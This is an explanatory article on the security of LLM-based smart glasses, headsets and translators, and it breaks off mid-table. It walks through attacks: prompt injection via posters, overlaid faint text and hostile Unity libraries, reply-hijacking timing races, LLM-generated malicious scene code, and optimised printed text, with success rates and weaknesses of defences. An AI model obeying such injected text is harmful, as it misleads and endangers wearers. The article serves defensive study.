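# Security of smart glasses, headsets and live translation tools that run on large language models

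## How glasses, headsets and live translators pass what they see and hear to a language model

Smart glasses are spectacles with a camera, microphones and small speakers in the frame, and sometimes a display in the lens. Headsets such as the Meta Quest 3 cover the eyes and show virtual objects, alone or over a live view of the room. Extended reality (XR) covers augmented, virtual and mixed reality. Live translators run on phones, earbuds or glasses and turn speech or text in one language into another. These products increasingly depend on a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to continue a sequence of words. The model usually runs on a remote server, and the device displays the answer or plays it as speech.

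A chatbot on a laptop mostly receives what its user types. Glasses also take in shop signs, other people's screens, the conversation at the next table and whatever arrives on the phone, and the wearer controls very little of that. Anyone who can put text, an image or a sound where the device will pick it up can try to change the assistant's answer or the actions it takes for the user. These inputs are part of the device's attack surface, which is the set of all points where an outsider can put something in or take something out.

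### Sales

The most reliable figure is from EssilorLuxottica, Meta's partner for Ray-Ban glasses, which sold more than 7 million AI glasses in 2025, according to its *Q4/FY 2025 Results* (2026). The market research firm Omdia counted 8.7 million shipped worldwide that year, up 322%, and attributed 7.4 million of them to Meta, according to Cyprus Mail's *Global AI glasses shipments surge in 2025 as Meta dominates market* (2026). The two counts are consistent, since they largely cover the same glasses.

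Analysts disagree about how fast smart glasses shipments grew in the first half of 2026. Omdia's *Global AI Glasses Shipments More Than Doubled in 1H26* (2026) put shipments at 4.2 million, up 127% from the first half of 2025, with Meta accounting for 81.3%. Counterpoint Research put growth over the same period at 263%, according to Horne (2026) in *The smart glasses market has more than doubled in the last year*. Omdia's figures imply that nearly 7 million glasses shipped in the second half of 2025, so shipments would have fallen steeply in the first half of 2026, unless Omdia has since revised its 2025 count. Counterpoint, by contrast, reported a 22% rise in glasses without displays over the same two half-years. IDC counted about 2.25 million glasses without displays in the first quarter of 2026 alone, compared with 2.7 million in all of 2024, according to Ubrani (2026) in *Smart Glasses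 Surge*. EssilorLuxottica's revenue from wearables, which include its hearing glasses, grew 20% at constant exchange rates in the third quarter of 2026, according to Boursorama's *EssilorLuxottica tiré par l'Asie et les lunettes connectées au 3e trimestre*.

Headsets sell in smaller numbers. Omdia's *Global XR headwear shipments fall 39% in 1H26* (2026) put combined shipments of headsets and XR display glasses at 1.9 million for the half-year, although Ubrani reported that IDC's own category of eyewear with displays grew 86% in the first quarter.

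Glasses without a display made up 96% of shipments in Counterpoint's tally, as Horne noted. This matters for security because most wearers therefore hear the answer once, in a confident voice, and have no text to reread.

### One question, from the microphone to the answer

A wearer might stop at a kerb and ask, "Is it safe to walk ahead?" *Evil Vizier* (Zhang, Shayegani and colleagues, 2025) surveys XR systems that use language models and draws from them a general path for such a question. *On the Promises and Challenges of AI-Powered XR Glasses as Embodied Software* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues) describes the hardware along that path, which consists of the glasses, a companion device such as a phone, and the cloud. Products differ in where each step runs, but the order is much the same.

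The wearer wakes the assistant with a phrase such as "Hey Meta", or on some headsets with a hand gesture. The microphone then records the question and any other audible sound, such as a passer-by talking, a shop loudspeaker or a video on somebody's phone.

Next the camera takes a picture. In QuestCameraKit, a set of templates for building camera apps on the Quest 3, this happens about a second after the spoken question, so that the user's hand has time to leave the view. Anyone who has put up a poster or label, or paid for a screen, within view controls part of what the picture shows. On a headset, software can also add to the picture. XR-Objects, a Google research prototype, sends the model a screenshot of the rendered view by default instead of the raw camera frame, so the image can include anything that other software draws on the display.

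A speech recogniser on the glasses, the phone or a server turns the recording into text. Some systems instead use an audio-language model, which takes sound directly. Transcripts often don't show who spoke, so the next stage may receive the wearer's words and words from a loudspeaker as one unlabelled text.

The phone, or the app on the headset, then assembles the request. It adds a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) and often the user's location and the earlier conversation. If the assistant has access to the user's accounts, it may also add messages or calendar entries, so a request about crossing the road can contain text written by the people who sent those messages. Whoever wrote a software library built into the app can also add to the request, because the library runs alongside the code that makes it.

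On the server, the whole bundle goes to a vision-language model, which takes images and text together and answers in text. The model may also fetch a web page, which lets whoever wrote the page influence the model's input too. The model's maker and operator can see or alter nearly everything at this stage. Researchers rarely treat them as attackers, but Gu and colleagues count sending raw sound and images to untrusted apps or remote servers among the main privacy risks of such glasses.

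The reply comes back as text, a speech synthesiser turns it into sound, and the speakers play it. Here too, code inside the app can interfere by playing something else over the answer. The wearer then decides whether to step off the kerb. Gu and colleagues borrow a term from robotics for this last link and treat the human as the system's main actuator, the part that moves. The camera records the result and the loop starts again. A blind wearer, for whom this question is most useful, has fewer ways to check a wrong answer before acting on it than a sighted wearer, who can glance at the traffic.

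### The same path in a live translator

A cascaded translator uses one module to recognise speech, a second to translate the text and a third to speak the result. An end-to-end translator does all of this with one model. The microphone can still pick up bystanders and loudspeakers, and if the translator accepts photographed signs or pasted messages, whoever wrote them can also supply its input.

Translators differ from assistants in two ways. First, a translator's normal input is an outsider's words, so a rule to listen only to the owner cannot help. With an assistant, the outsider has to get something in alongside the user's own words. Second, the user cannot judge the output, because anyone able to compare the translation with the original would not need it, so a fluent mistranslation may never be noticed.

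The cascaded design produces an intermediate written transcript that a filter or a user can inspect, whereas an end-to-end model doesn't have to produce one.

### Why prompt injection arises

A language model works on a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words in numerical form, and computes what is likely to come next. Every contribution described above ends up in that sequence. For the question at the kerb it looks roughly like this:

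developer's instructions + wearer's question + picture + location, messages, web text → answer

The plus signs mean only that one part follows another. Developers mark where each part begins and train models to give the developer's and the user's parts priority over the rest. But the model learns this priority from examples, as it learns grammar, and the result is only a tendency. The model may still follow a sentence in the picture as a command. Prompt injection is input that the model should treat as content to process but follows as an instruction. It is called indirect prompt injection when a third party has placed it in something that the user's model will later read, see or hear, and this is the usual form with glasses and translators.

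Databases once had a similar weakness. An attacker could type code into a form's surname field, and the database would run it. Programmers largely solved this by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database never interprets a surname as code. Language models have no established equivalent, and it is hard to see how a simple one would work, because people buy them to act on what text means in context. A wearer who looks at a recipe and says "take me through this" wants the model to take instructions from the picture. Banning the model from following any instructions it finds in an image would block this use as well as the attack.

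The same problem arises with images. An encoder converts the image into lists of numbers that go into the same sequence as the words. These models also learn to read writing in photographs, so a sentence on a poster can have much the same effect as a typed one. Audio-language models convert speech in a similar way.

An injected instruction is addressed to the model and changes its task, for instance from describing the scene to reading out an advertisement. A false notice that a footbridge is open misleads the assistant as it would a person, but doesn't change its task. The two can be hard to separate in practice. Zhang and colleagues tested Ray-Ban Meta glasses with both misleading stickers and written instructions.

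### Adversarial perturbation

The other main way to corrupt the input does not depend on words at all. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image or sound, computed so that the model gives a wrong or chosen output. In its usual form the attacker looks for the change δ that solves

minimise L( f(x + δ), y\* ), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here x is the original input, as a list of pixel values or sound samples, and f is the model. y\* is the output the attacker wants, and L measures how far the model's actual output is from it. The condition on the right keeps the change small by preventing any value in δ from exceeding ε. If pixels run from 0 to 255 and ε is 8, each pixel can get lighter or darker by at most 8, which most people would not notice.

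An attacker who has the model's weights can calculate which direction to change each pixel to lower L, make a small change in that direction and repeat. Without the weights, the attacker can compute δ on a similar open model and hope it also works on the target, or send the target many queries and learn from the replies. These attacks are harder on a real street, where distance, angle and light vary. The attacker has to find a change that works across many simulated conditions, which often produces a larger and more visible pattern. Echo and noise cause the same difficulty for sound that travels through a room.

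An injection works through its meaning, so anyone who can write a sentence can attempt one, and the same sentence may work on models from different companies. A perturbation instead exploits how a particular model responds numerically to its input, and a person perceives it as faint noise or not at all. The two attacks therefore need different defences. A filter that searches a transcript for suspicious instructions won't detect a perturbation, while blurring or compressing the input can weaken a perturbation but leave a printed sentence legible. An attacker can also combine the methods by computing a perturbation that makes a model respond as though it had received a written command.

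### What the design of a system means for an attacker

Which of these routes are open depends on how the developer built the system. Zhang and colleagues reviewed over 95 papers to compare system designs, favouring those with open code or a detailed description of the architecture, and sorted about 25 of them by four attributes. Nearly all describe research prototypes, so the proportions are weak evidence about products on sale, but the attributes apply well to those products too.

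Of the systems in their summary table, 17 use a microphone, 15 use a camera and 8 track the user's gaze; a few read motion sensors. Each input gives attackers a possible route to the language model, and leaving one out removes that route. Even Realities, which Omdia ranked second in the first half of 2026 with 102,000 units, sells glasses with neither camera nor speakers. An instruction on a poster can't reach these glasses directly, whichever model they use, but what people nearby say still affects their transcription feature.

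A system's outputs limit what an attacker can gain. Fifteen of the systems answer with sound or with overlays, such as a label on an object or an arrow on the pavement. In the other ten, the model writes code, typically to create virtual objects, so a corrupted output can delete objects, block the user's view or copy sensor data. Zhang and colleagues list the possible harms as denial of service, confusion, danger to the user's safety, theft of data and changes beyond what the user asked for. Attackers could also do serious harm through assistants that can make tool calls, meaning actions in other software such as sending a message. Gu and colleagues expect glasses to develop this ability, with one agent in the operating system cooperating with others that handle tasks such as restaurant reservations.

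Ten of the systems use one language model and fifteen use several, for instance a vision model that describes the scene and a second model that plans from the description. Zhang and colleagues conclude that longer pipelines have more vulnerabilities, since corrupted data can enter at different stages. That seems right but incomplete. Attackers can interfere at each handover, but developers can also add a check there, and a system with a single model has fewer handovers.

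The last attribute is what triggers a call to the model. Seventeen systems call it on request ("reactive" in the paper) and seven call it automatically, at intervals or when a new object appears ("proactive"). Automatic calls give an attacker more chances, but the attacker can't easily tell when they occur. Calls on request are rarer but come with a cue, such as a gesture or a wake phrase, that malicious code can wait for. This reasoning applies to an attacker who has to act at the right moment. An attacker who puts up a poster doesn't need to time anything, because the poster can stay up for a month and glasses that call the model automatically will pass what they see of it to the model without the wearer asking anything.

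The table and the text classify two systems differently. XR-Objects has one language model in the table and several in the text. Microsoft's SIGMA, a research system for guiding people through tasks, is listed as automatic in the table but described as working on request in the text. These inconsistencies don't affect the argument about attackers, but they mean the counts are approximate.

### Six positions for an attacker

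A threat model describes who the attacker is, what they can reach, what they know and what they want. For glasses, headsets and translators, there are six positions an attacker might reach.

| Position | Where the attacker gets in | What the attacker needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Code inside the app | The request, the display or the playback | A developer who builds the attacker's library into an app |
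| An object in the scene | The picture | A spot in the camera's view |
| A sound | The recording | A voice, loudspeaker or audio file that reaches the microphone or the model |
| The sender of a text | Messages, invitations, web pages, text for translation | An address to write to, or a page that the assistant or user will open |
| The wearer | The question, and the choice of whom to point the device at | The device itself |
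| Someone within radio range or holding the device | The wireless link, the stored data or the device's own software | Closeness or possession, and usually technical skill |

The positions differ considerably in how many people an attacker can reach. A sticker affects the people who look at it, whatever brand of glasses they wear. A library affects every user of every app that includes it, without its author having to meet them. Zhang and colleagues chose this position for their attacks on headset software, and note that developers routinely get such packages from Unity's Asset Store or GitHub. The sender of a text can reach thousands of people at once from another continent.

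The wearer is the only attacker in the table who does not act against the device's owner. The device works exactly as designed, and the harm falls on the person facing the wearer, so protection against injection does not help that person. Somebody with radio or physical access may also have no need to deceive the model, because control of the device's software would let them take the camera feed directly or replace the answer.

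Attackers can also combine positions. For example, a message could make the phone play a sound that gives the assistant a command. This would be an exploit chain, a series of steps in which each step uses the result of the one before.

Researchers most often compare attacks by their attack success rate, the share of trials in which the output met the attacker's stated goal. If a model gives the attacker's chosen answer in 30 of 100 trials, the rate is 30%. The rate depends heavily on the goal. Making an assistant say something wrong is far easier than making it say a particular sentence, so two papers with the same percentage may have measured very different things. The rate also describes only a single attempt. An attack that works one time in five has a probability of 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%, of succeeding at least once in ten independent tries, and an attack on a poster in a busy street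 has more than ten tries in a morning. Some studies give no rate. Zhang and colleagues present their four attacks as proofs of concept, with individual questions and answers, which show that the attacks can work but not how often.

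## A hostile software library inside a headset app

Developers usually build a headset app in a game engine, which supplies the graphics, physics and input handling, and add other people's packages for jobs such as recognising objects or reading the camera. Zhang and colleagues put malicious code in one of those packages. The package still does its advertised job, and a developer includes it without knowing about the malicious code. They used this method to attack QuestCameraKit on the Meta Quest 3, Google's XR-Objects and Microsoft's LLMR. Their fourth attack, on Ray-Ban Meta glasses, needs no code on the device.

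### What a library can reach

Unity is the most common engine in the Meta Quest store, according to *AUTOVR* (2025), which presents a tool for finding leaks of personal data in virtual reality apps. A Unity app consists of scenes, which contain game objects such as walls, buttons and players. Developers attach components to these objects, such as a script that runs when the user touches one. App developers and library authors both write their scripts in C#, and Unity's usual build process translates all of them into C++. Once the app is running, no boundary separates the developer's scripts from the library's.

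An advertisement on a web page usually sits in an iframe, a frame that the browser keeps apart from the rest of the page. Unity has no equivalent, so a library can look up the objects in a scene, read their positions, add its own objects and listen for events such as a hand gesture.

The library can also use the app's permissions. On the Quest 3, an app needs the user's permission to use the headset's cameras, as it does for the microphone, according to UploadVR's *Quest 3's Passthrough Camera API Is Out Now*. The user gives this permission to the whole app and can't withhold it from one library inside it. The survey *Software Engineering Practice in the Virtual Reality/Augmented Reality Software Life Cycle* (2026) describes earlier research on a related problem, "hidden operations", in which an app runs additional image processing in the background without the user's knowledge.

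Isolating apps from one another doesn't protect against a hostile library inside one of them. *Benchmarking Vision-Language Models under Contradictory Virtual Content Attacks in Augmented Reality* (2026) assumes a trustworthy operating system that keeps apps out of each other's memory. Misleading virtual content is still possible under its threat model because the content comes from within an app the user has chosen to run.

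Zhang and colleagues assume that the attacker's library can use only methods, objects and events that the host app or the system has declared public, and that it can't cancel a request to the language model once the app has started it. The library therefore has to change something around the request, such as the picture, the wording or the playback. Limiting the library to public code probably understates what a real attacker could do. In C#, declaring something private mainly keeps programs orderly, and other code in the same app can often get round it with reflection, a standard feature for inspecting and using code at run time.

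### A second answer played over the first

Zhang and colleagues say Meta released QuestCameraKit, but UploadVR reported that a Meta engineer, Roberto Coviello, published it separately from the company's five official samples. Either way, it is code for developers to copy, and a weakness in it affects users only if a developer copies that weakness into an app.

One QuestCameraKit template connects the headset to an OpenAI vision-language model, GPT-4o in these tests. The user makes a hand gesture and asks a question aloud. About a second later, the app takes a picture, sends it to the model with the transcribed question, and plays the reply as speech.

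The attack relies on timing. The system reports the hand gesture to any code in the app that listens for it. Zhang and colleagues hid a script in a harmless-looking game object, where it waited for the gesture and sent the model its own request 1.1 seconds later. QuestCameraKit plays a later answer over an earlier one, so the reply to the attacker's request displaced the reply to the user's. The user heard it in the expected voice at about the expected time.

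They give five examples of this. In one, a user who asked for a description of the view heard the opening of a fairy tale instead. In another, a user asked for the way to a door on the left and was told "Opposite to the left side." They also tried to make the model suggest a dangerous movement. GPT-4o's safety training led it to refuse, but the refusal played in place of the description the user had asked for.

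It is unclear how often this would work. The script's delay is only about a tenth of a second longer than the app's own, and a remote model's reply time can easily vary by more than that between calls. I expect the attacker's answer would sometimes arrive first, and the real answer would then play over the false one. Zhang and colleagues report no success rates and didn't test whether users notice the interruption.

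When QuestCameraKit appeared in March 2025, Meta's store did not yet accept apps that used the camera interface. Meta has since allowed them, as it announced in *Explore a New Era of Mixed Reality with the Passthrough Camera API*. Meta also offers its own Unity components for speech recognition, cloud models and speech synthesis, which developers can join into much the same chain. That similarity is a reason to check Meta's components for the timing weakness, but it is not evidence that they have the weakness.

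### Faint text in a screenshot

XR-Objects runs on Android and attaches menus to real objects in the camera's view. For a bottle of juice, the menu might show a name, a price and a calorie count. A detector finds the bottle and draws a box around it. The app takes a screenshot, crops it to the box and sends the cropped image and a fixed prompt to a language model. Zhang and colleagues used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. The app stores the model's reply, works out the bottle's position from depth data and displays the menu there.

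The screenshot is the weak point, because a library that can draw on the screen can add text to the image the model receives. Zhang and colleagues wrote a library that laid nearly transparent text over the view. Any text inside the box went to the model along with the image of the bottle, and the model followed it as an instruction.

The published picture shows a drink with a price of 9,999 dollars. Other instructions made the model give a false name, report 50 calories whatever the real figure, state that a product contained no allergens, or call it fresh even if it had expired. One made it return no information, which left the menu empty. The allergen statement is more worrying than the price, which nobody is likely to believe. It looks like an ordinary label, and a person with an allergy could act on it.

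The model in XR-Objects infers price and calories from a picture, so users should expect mistakes even without an attack. This makes sabotage harder to recognise, because a wrong calorie count looks the same whether the model guessed badly or somebody interfered.

The attack depends on text that the model can read and the user overlooks. A user who noticed an instruction about allergens floating over a bottle would probably become suspicious. Zhang and colleagues describe the text as visually subtle, but they give no results for different levels of transparency, and no outside participants looked at the screen. Results might also differ considerably with lighting, such as between a bright shop and a dark kitchen.

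### Interface attacks without a language model

Hostile libraries could already do a good deal of damage before developers connected headsets to language models. Cheng (2025), in *Toward Safer Augmented Reality*, presents attacks between an app and a library inside it on five platforms. They exploit three features of 3D interfaces:

- **Same space:** two virtual objects can occupy the same position.
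- **Invisibility:** an object the user can't see may still receive clicks.
- **Synthetic input:** code can generate a click that the user never made.

| Attack | Demonstrated on | What happens | Platforms affected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clickjacking | ARKit (Apple) | The user taps a bait object, and an advertisement in the same place receives the tap | 3 of 5, one of them unreliably |
| Blocked input | HoloLens 2 (Microsoft) | An invisible box around an object, or around the user, absorbs every attempt to select something | 5 of 5 |
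| Forged input | ARCore (Google) | Code clicks an advertisement behind the user's back | 5 of 5 |
| Interception | Quest 2 (Meta) | An invisible layer over a keypad records the PIN and passes it on, so the keypad still works | 5 of 5 |
| Erasure | WebXR (browsers) | A transparent object makes the object behind it disappear | 1 of 5 |

Cheng and collaborators demonstrated each attack on one platform. For the last column, they tested whether the other platforms had the features each attack needs, repeating each test five times. On Apple's platform, for instance, when two cubes overlapped, the second was always the visible one, but the first received the tap. None of the five platforms let an app distinguish a real click from a synthetic one.

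Banning these features would break legitimate apps. Cheng mentions Pokémon Go, which uses invisible objects as placeholders for characters still in development, and medical training apps that make virtual material transparent so surgeons can see past it. A shooting game may use synthetic input to work out what a shot has hit.

### Making the model write the attack

LLMR, Microsoft's research system for the HoloLens 2, lets a user create virtual objects by describing them. A request such as "create a sphere" passes through five language model roles. One plans the work, another selects the skills needed, and a third describes the current scene. A fourth, the Builder, writes the Unity code, and the last, the Inspector, uses the compiler's messages to help correct errors.

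Before the Builder starts, LLMR puts the refined request into a text field that any code in the app can change. A library that edits this field changes the order after the user has given it. Zhang and colleagues did this with requests for a sphere, and the results fall into four groups:

- **A different object.** The user received a cube.
- **Interference with the interface.** The Builder placed a large cube over the sphere, put an invisible barrier in front of the user, or generated synthetic input. These are the attacks from Cheng's work, except that a language model now wrote the code.
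- **Damage to the scene.** The code also deleted every other object.
- **Reading data.** The code printed the headset's performance figures, the user's coordinates or the readings of the motion sensors.

Zhang and colleagues call the last group data exfiltration, which normally means that data leaves the device, but the code they demonstrate writes the data to a log. They raise the possibility that an attacker could send the log to another person by attaching it to an object that several users share in a joint session.

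All the attacks got past the Inspector, which is unsurprising because it looks for code that doesn't compile, and code that deletes a scene can compile.

Newer tools also use language models to plan Unity code. *OrchestrXR* (2026) describes a system that turns a researcher's idea into a prototype for an XR study. Its planning model receives a summary of the scene and an instruction to treat that summary as the authoritative source. If a hostile library could alter the scene before the system summarised it, the planner would receive false information that it had been instructed to treat as authoritative. I don't know of any test of this attack.

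### GPT-5 as a checker

Zhang and colleagues also tested the obvious defence of having another language model look for malicious code. They gave GPT-5 14 malicious instructions in one test and the code that resulted from each in the other. GPT-5 also received a list of five kinds of attack and had to answer yes or no.

GPT-5 flagged 4 of the 14 cases from the code and 4 from the instructions. Together the two tests caught 6 cases, including 2 that both caught, and missed the other 8. GPT-5 did particularly badly on data exfiltration and on changes to an object's behaviour. Fourteen cases give only a rough estimate. Even if they were a random sample of possible attacks, which they aren't, a 95% confidence interval for the combined detection rate would run from about 21% to 67%.

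The researchers suspect that GPT-5's training data contained too little about XR code and its dangers. Another possible explanation is that neither of the published prompts gives GPT-5 a separate record of what the user asked for. Printing the frame rate is a routine debugging step, and deleting every other object is harmless if the user wants an empty room. These actions are malicious because the user didn't ask for them. A checker that could compare the user's original words with the finished code might do better, provided that the library couldn't also alter the record of those words.

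The test also contained no harmless cases, so a checker that flagged everything would have scored 14 out of 14 and been useless in practice. Zhang and colleagues don't give a false alarm rate, which matters as much as the detection rate. Newer models than GPT-5 might find more of the attacks, but they would also need to be tested on harmless code.

### What the language model adds

A serious objection to all three attacks is that an attacker whose code is already inside the app may have no reason to use the language model. That code could draw a false price on the screen itself, play a recording over the assistant's answer, or read the headset's position directly from Unity.

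Other research supports the objection. *Is It Real?* (2026) examines a compromised mixed reality app that helps people with tasks. Its four scenarios cover advertising, biased shopping advice, disruption of a tidying task and misdirection of someone who is walking. None requires the raw camera picture, because the ordinary functions for drawing virtual objects are enough. Cheng and collaborators also tested manipulated content on 21 people. In an attention task, most participants scored 5 or 6 without interference but only 4 under attack. So deceptive content can affect people without a language model behind it.

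Zhang and colleagues answer that attackers previously had to design interface attacks by hand for each scene, whereas a model can generate them for any scene. I think this is only partly right. Cheng's team put an invisible box around the user that blocks every virtual object in every scene, and an attacker can write it without knowing what the scene contains. A library can also get a target's position from the engine.

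The model has a clearer advantage when an attack depends on real things that the engine has no data on. Falsifying the calorie count of a rival's drink, for example, requires recognising the drink, which a vision-language model can do without special training. Zhang and colleagues give such unfair competition as a motive for attacking XR-Objects, but none of their published instructions has the model identify a brand, so they haven't shown that step.

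The model also makes a false answer more plausible, though probably not by much. A generated answer can fit the user's question, which a prerecorded answer usually can't. But a library could make a false answer seem familiar without the model, by imitating the style of a menu or using a similar synthetic voice.

A more important difference is what the app stores. If a library draws a false label over a menu, the user is misled but the app's own records stay correct. In the XR-Objects attack, the false information enters those records, which the app uses to decide which actions to offer for the object. This matters more in apps that do more automatically with the model's replies.

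Concealment may be the strongest reason to involve the model. If a library itself deletes objects or reads the user's location, a careful reviewer could find the code that does so. In the LLMR attack, the library contains a sentence and a command that puts it in a text field. The harmful code doesn't exist until the host app's own model writes it, so a reviewer who examines the library beforehand has much less evidence of the attack. Zhang and colleagues didn't submit their libraries to an app store or a security scanner, so they haven't shown that the attack would escape detection there. GPT-5 missed 10 of the 14 instructions even when it was given the text, which offers some support for the idea.

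### How far the advice to developers helps

Zhang and colleagues recommend that developers keep the events and triggers around a model request private. This would have blocked the LLMR attack as they carried it out, because the library couldn't have reached the text field. It helps less with QuestCameraKit, because the hand gesture is a system event that developers can't hide from other code in the app, though they could start the request another way. A library can also use reflection to reach private code, so this measure would only slow it down unless it keeps to the public interface.

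They also advise developers to keep the system prompt secret and add defensive instructions to it. As evidence, they report that effective prompts were harder to write for QuestCameraKit, whose system prompt was private, than for XR-Objects, whose prompt was public. But the two systems also used different models, and the attacks reached them by different routes, so the comparison can't show that secrecy made the difference. A prompt stored inside the app is also poorly hidden from a library in the same app, so keeping it on the developer's server would be safer.

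The advice about screenshots is better founded. An app that sends the model the camera's picture instead of the rendered view leaves out everything a library has drawn, including the faint text. XR-Objects also keeps the cropped image in a public field, which the developer would have to protect too. But the camera's picture also leaves out virtual objects, which the model needs in some apps, such as an assistant that helps people arrange virtual furniture. For such apps, Zhang and colleagues suggest marking the virtual parts of the image, masking text in them, or describing the objects to the model in structured data. An app could also compare the rendered view with the camera's picture to detect suspicious additions.

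Finally, they recommend the strongest available model. A better model might ignore the instructions in a screenshot more often, but it makes no difference to the timing attack. In that attack, the attacker asks a separate question, and even a perfect answer to it plays over the one the user wanted. The app has to prevent this by tracking which reply belongs to which request and playing only the replies to its own requests.

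### Isolating libraries from the rest of the app

All of this advice leaves developers to defend their apps against code they added themselves. A more thorough solution would limit what the library can do.

Arya, a prototype from 2017, was an early step in this direction and controlled what augmented reality apps could display. According to *Security and Privacy Approaches in Mixed Reality* (2018), it enforced rules drawn partly from Microsoft's guidelines for HoloLens developers, and its designers evaluated it in simulated scenarios. Such rules could stop a library from covering the user's view, but they would be much less useful against a false calorie count, because it takes up the same space on the screen as a true one.

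AdCube comes closer to defending against these attacks. It confines advertising code in web-based virtual reality and restricts where that code can place objects. Cheng argues that the same idea could mitigate attacks in which a library mixes its own virtual content with the host's. The faint text in XR-Objects is one such attack. To stop the timing attack, which needs only a gesture event and a loudspeaker, confinement would also have to block the library's access to those.

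The problem remains unsolved even on the web, where browsers have isolated outside content on ordinary pages for years. *Software Engineering Practice in the Virtual Reality/Augmented Reality Software Life Cycle* lists the lack of iframe isolation among the weaknesses that malicious advertisers can exploit in WebXR. No published system seems to confine libraries in Unity apps the way AdCube confines advertisements.

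One reason is that a 3D scene is harder to divide than a web page. A browser can confine an advertisement to a rectangle, but virtual objects move and overlap, and which one is in front depends on where the user stands. Many libraries are also useful because they can access the rest of the scene. A package that lets users pick up objects, for example, has to know where the hands and the objects are. An engine could run each library separately and pass it only the data it needs, but it would have to do so for every frame, typically at least 72 times a second.

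It may be easier to protect the request to the model than the whole scene. The operating system could take the picture, send it with the user's question and play the reply, while the app received only a copy of the text. A library could not then add words to the picture or change the question. The operating system would also have to silence the app's other sounds during the answer, or the library could still play audio over it.

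## Printed text in front of smart glasses

Sending the model the camera's own picture excludes anything a hostile library draws on the display, but the picture can still contain words on a sheet of paper taped to a wall. *Devil in the Lens* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures how often such text changes a model's answer when the picture comes from smart glasses.

The weakness predates the glasses. *QuISE* (2026), which proposes a defence, traces it to 2021 work on CLIP, a model that matches pictures with words, where a misleading label in a picture could outweigh the object shown. By 2024, researchers had used text in an image to replace a model's original task with another. In most of these experiments the attacker controlled the image and knew the question, whereas someone wearing smart glasses takes the picture from wherever they are standing and asks the question privately.

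### Writing for a question the attacker can't hear

Suppose an attacker wants to leave a notice beside a staircase. A wearer might ask whether the path is safe, what lies ahead or where the stairs lead. The attacker can't know which, but the place narrows down the likely questions. Li and colleagues turn this into an optimisation problem:

π\* = arg max E[ A( f(q, g(x; π)) ) ], with q drawn from Qₛ and π chosen from Πₛ

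Here s is the type of scene, such as a staircase, and Qₛ is the range of questions people are likely to ask there. The injection π consists of the words and their appearance (position, size and orientation), and Πₛ contains the injections that would look plausible in that scene. g(x; π) is the view x with the text in it, and f(q, g(x; π)) is the model's answer to question q. A indicates whether that answer meets the attacker's goal, and E is the average over the likely questions. The attacker wants π\*, the injection with the highest average.

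Averaging over questions changes which text is best for the attacker. A notice that always works on one of four equally likely questions, and never on the other three, scores 0.25. A notice that works half the time on each of the four scores 0.5, so the attacker should prefer it even though it is never certain to work.

Printing and photographing every candidate text would take too long, so Li and colleagues tested the candidates digitally first. They had GPT-5.2 write texts of at most 15 words, pasted each one below a clean image of the scene, and scored it on a sample of likely questions. They then printed the best. The highest-scoring texts worked better than lower-scoring ones across the models, most clearly with Google's Gemini and Alibaba's Qwen models.

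Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models*, also assume that the attacker doesn't know the question, but their attack uses the assistant's name. In a small trial, they told four models that they were called Nova and asked them to count the stoplights in a picture that also contained a competing instruction. When the instruction named nobody, ChatGPT and Claude obeyed it, while Gemini and Doubao, a Chinese model, carried on counting. All four ignored an instruction addressed to Bob and obeyed one addressed to Nova. The names of commercial assistants are public, and many wearers say them aloud each time they ask something.

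### Six scenarios and twelve models

Li and colleagues chose six situations in which a wearer might rely on the glasses.

| Scenario | What the wearer wants | What the text tells the model to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refusal | A summary of slides or a whiteboard | Skip the analysis and output a fixed phrase |
| Navigation | The way to the exit | Give the opposite direction |
| Safety | To know whether the path ahead is safe | Report flat ground where there are stairs |
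| Toxic content | Help with a textbook or other written material | Include an offensive word |
| Bias | A description of a person | Describe the person negatively |
| Framing | An explanation of a poster or notice | Give only negative opinions |

The digital tests used 600 images, 100 for each scenario, with the text added by computer. The physical tests used more than 200 photographs of printed text in real indoor settings, taken with Meta smart glasses from the wearer's point of view. Both sets of tests used the same 12 vision-language models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Alibaba.

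The researchers used the glasses only as a camera and sent the photographs to the models separately, bypassing the glasses' own assistant. A commercial assistant adds its own system prompt, may filter inputs or answers, and may compress the picture differently. The results therefore describe models that could power smart glasses, and the rate for a finished product could be higher or lower.

GPT-5.2 judged the answers by a fairly strict criterion. In the navigation scenario, an attack counted as successful only if the model gave the wrong direction without attributing it to the text in the scene. If the model answered that, according to a notice, the exit was to the right, the attack had failed. This seems reasonable because the wearer then knows where the claim comes from and can doubt it.

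The results tables have no column for photographs without the injected text. This matters most for the safety scenario, because a model can overlook stairs even without an attack, and that mistake would count as a success for the attacker.

### Distance and the size of the letters

Distance had a larger effect than any other physical condition. With all six scenarios combined, the attack success rate for Qwen3-VL-235B, the most vulnerable model, fell from 66.7% at 1 metre to 28.6% at 2.5 metres. For GPT-4o, it fell from 26.2% to zero over the same distances.

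Most of the published rates are multiples of 1/42, which suggests 42 photographs at each distance. If so, GPT-4o went from 11 successes to none. No successes in 42 trials is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%, and photographs of the same few scenes aren't fully independent, which makes the zero even less certain.

Dim light and a 45-degree angle usually lowered the rate by a few percentage points, although three models followed the text slightly more often in dim light than in bright. Li and colleagues also report that text near the top of the picture generally worked better, but the evidence is weak. Qwen3-VL-235B was most vulnerable to text at the top right (78.6%) and least vulnerable to text at the top left (51.7%). The rates suggest about 14 photographs for each position, so a single photograph changes the rate by about seven points.

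Distance probably matters because the letters take up fewer pixels. Ling and colleagues varied text size in a simulated city. As the text shrank from 13% to 3% on their scale, the attack's success rate against GPT-4o fell from 92% to 8%. Ten volunteers rated the text's legibility from 1 to 5. They still gave it a 4 at the 5% size, where the attack never worked on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and worked only 8% of the time on a Gemini 1 Flash model. An attacker who shrinks the text to hide it from passers-by would therefore often find that the attack fails while people can still read the text.

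But an attacker can make up for distance with a larger sign. Letters two and a half times as tall look the same size at 2.5 metres as the originals did at 1 metre. The distance results suggest that a discreet note has a limited range, but they don't rule out an attack using a poster across the street.

### A maximum of 60% in the abstract and 100% in a table

*Devil in the Lens* reports in its abstract a maximum attack success rate of 96% in simulated settings and 60% in real ones. However, its results for individual scenarios include several rates of 100%. Those results come from bright photographs taken within 2 metres. The table below shows results for six of the 12 models before any defence was applied.

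| Model | Refusal | Navigation | Safety | Bias | Framing | Toxic content |
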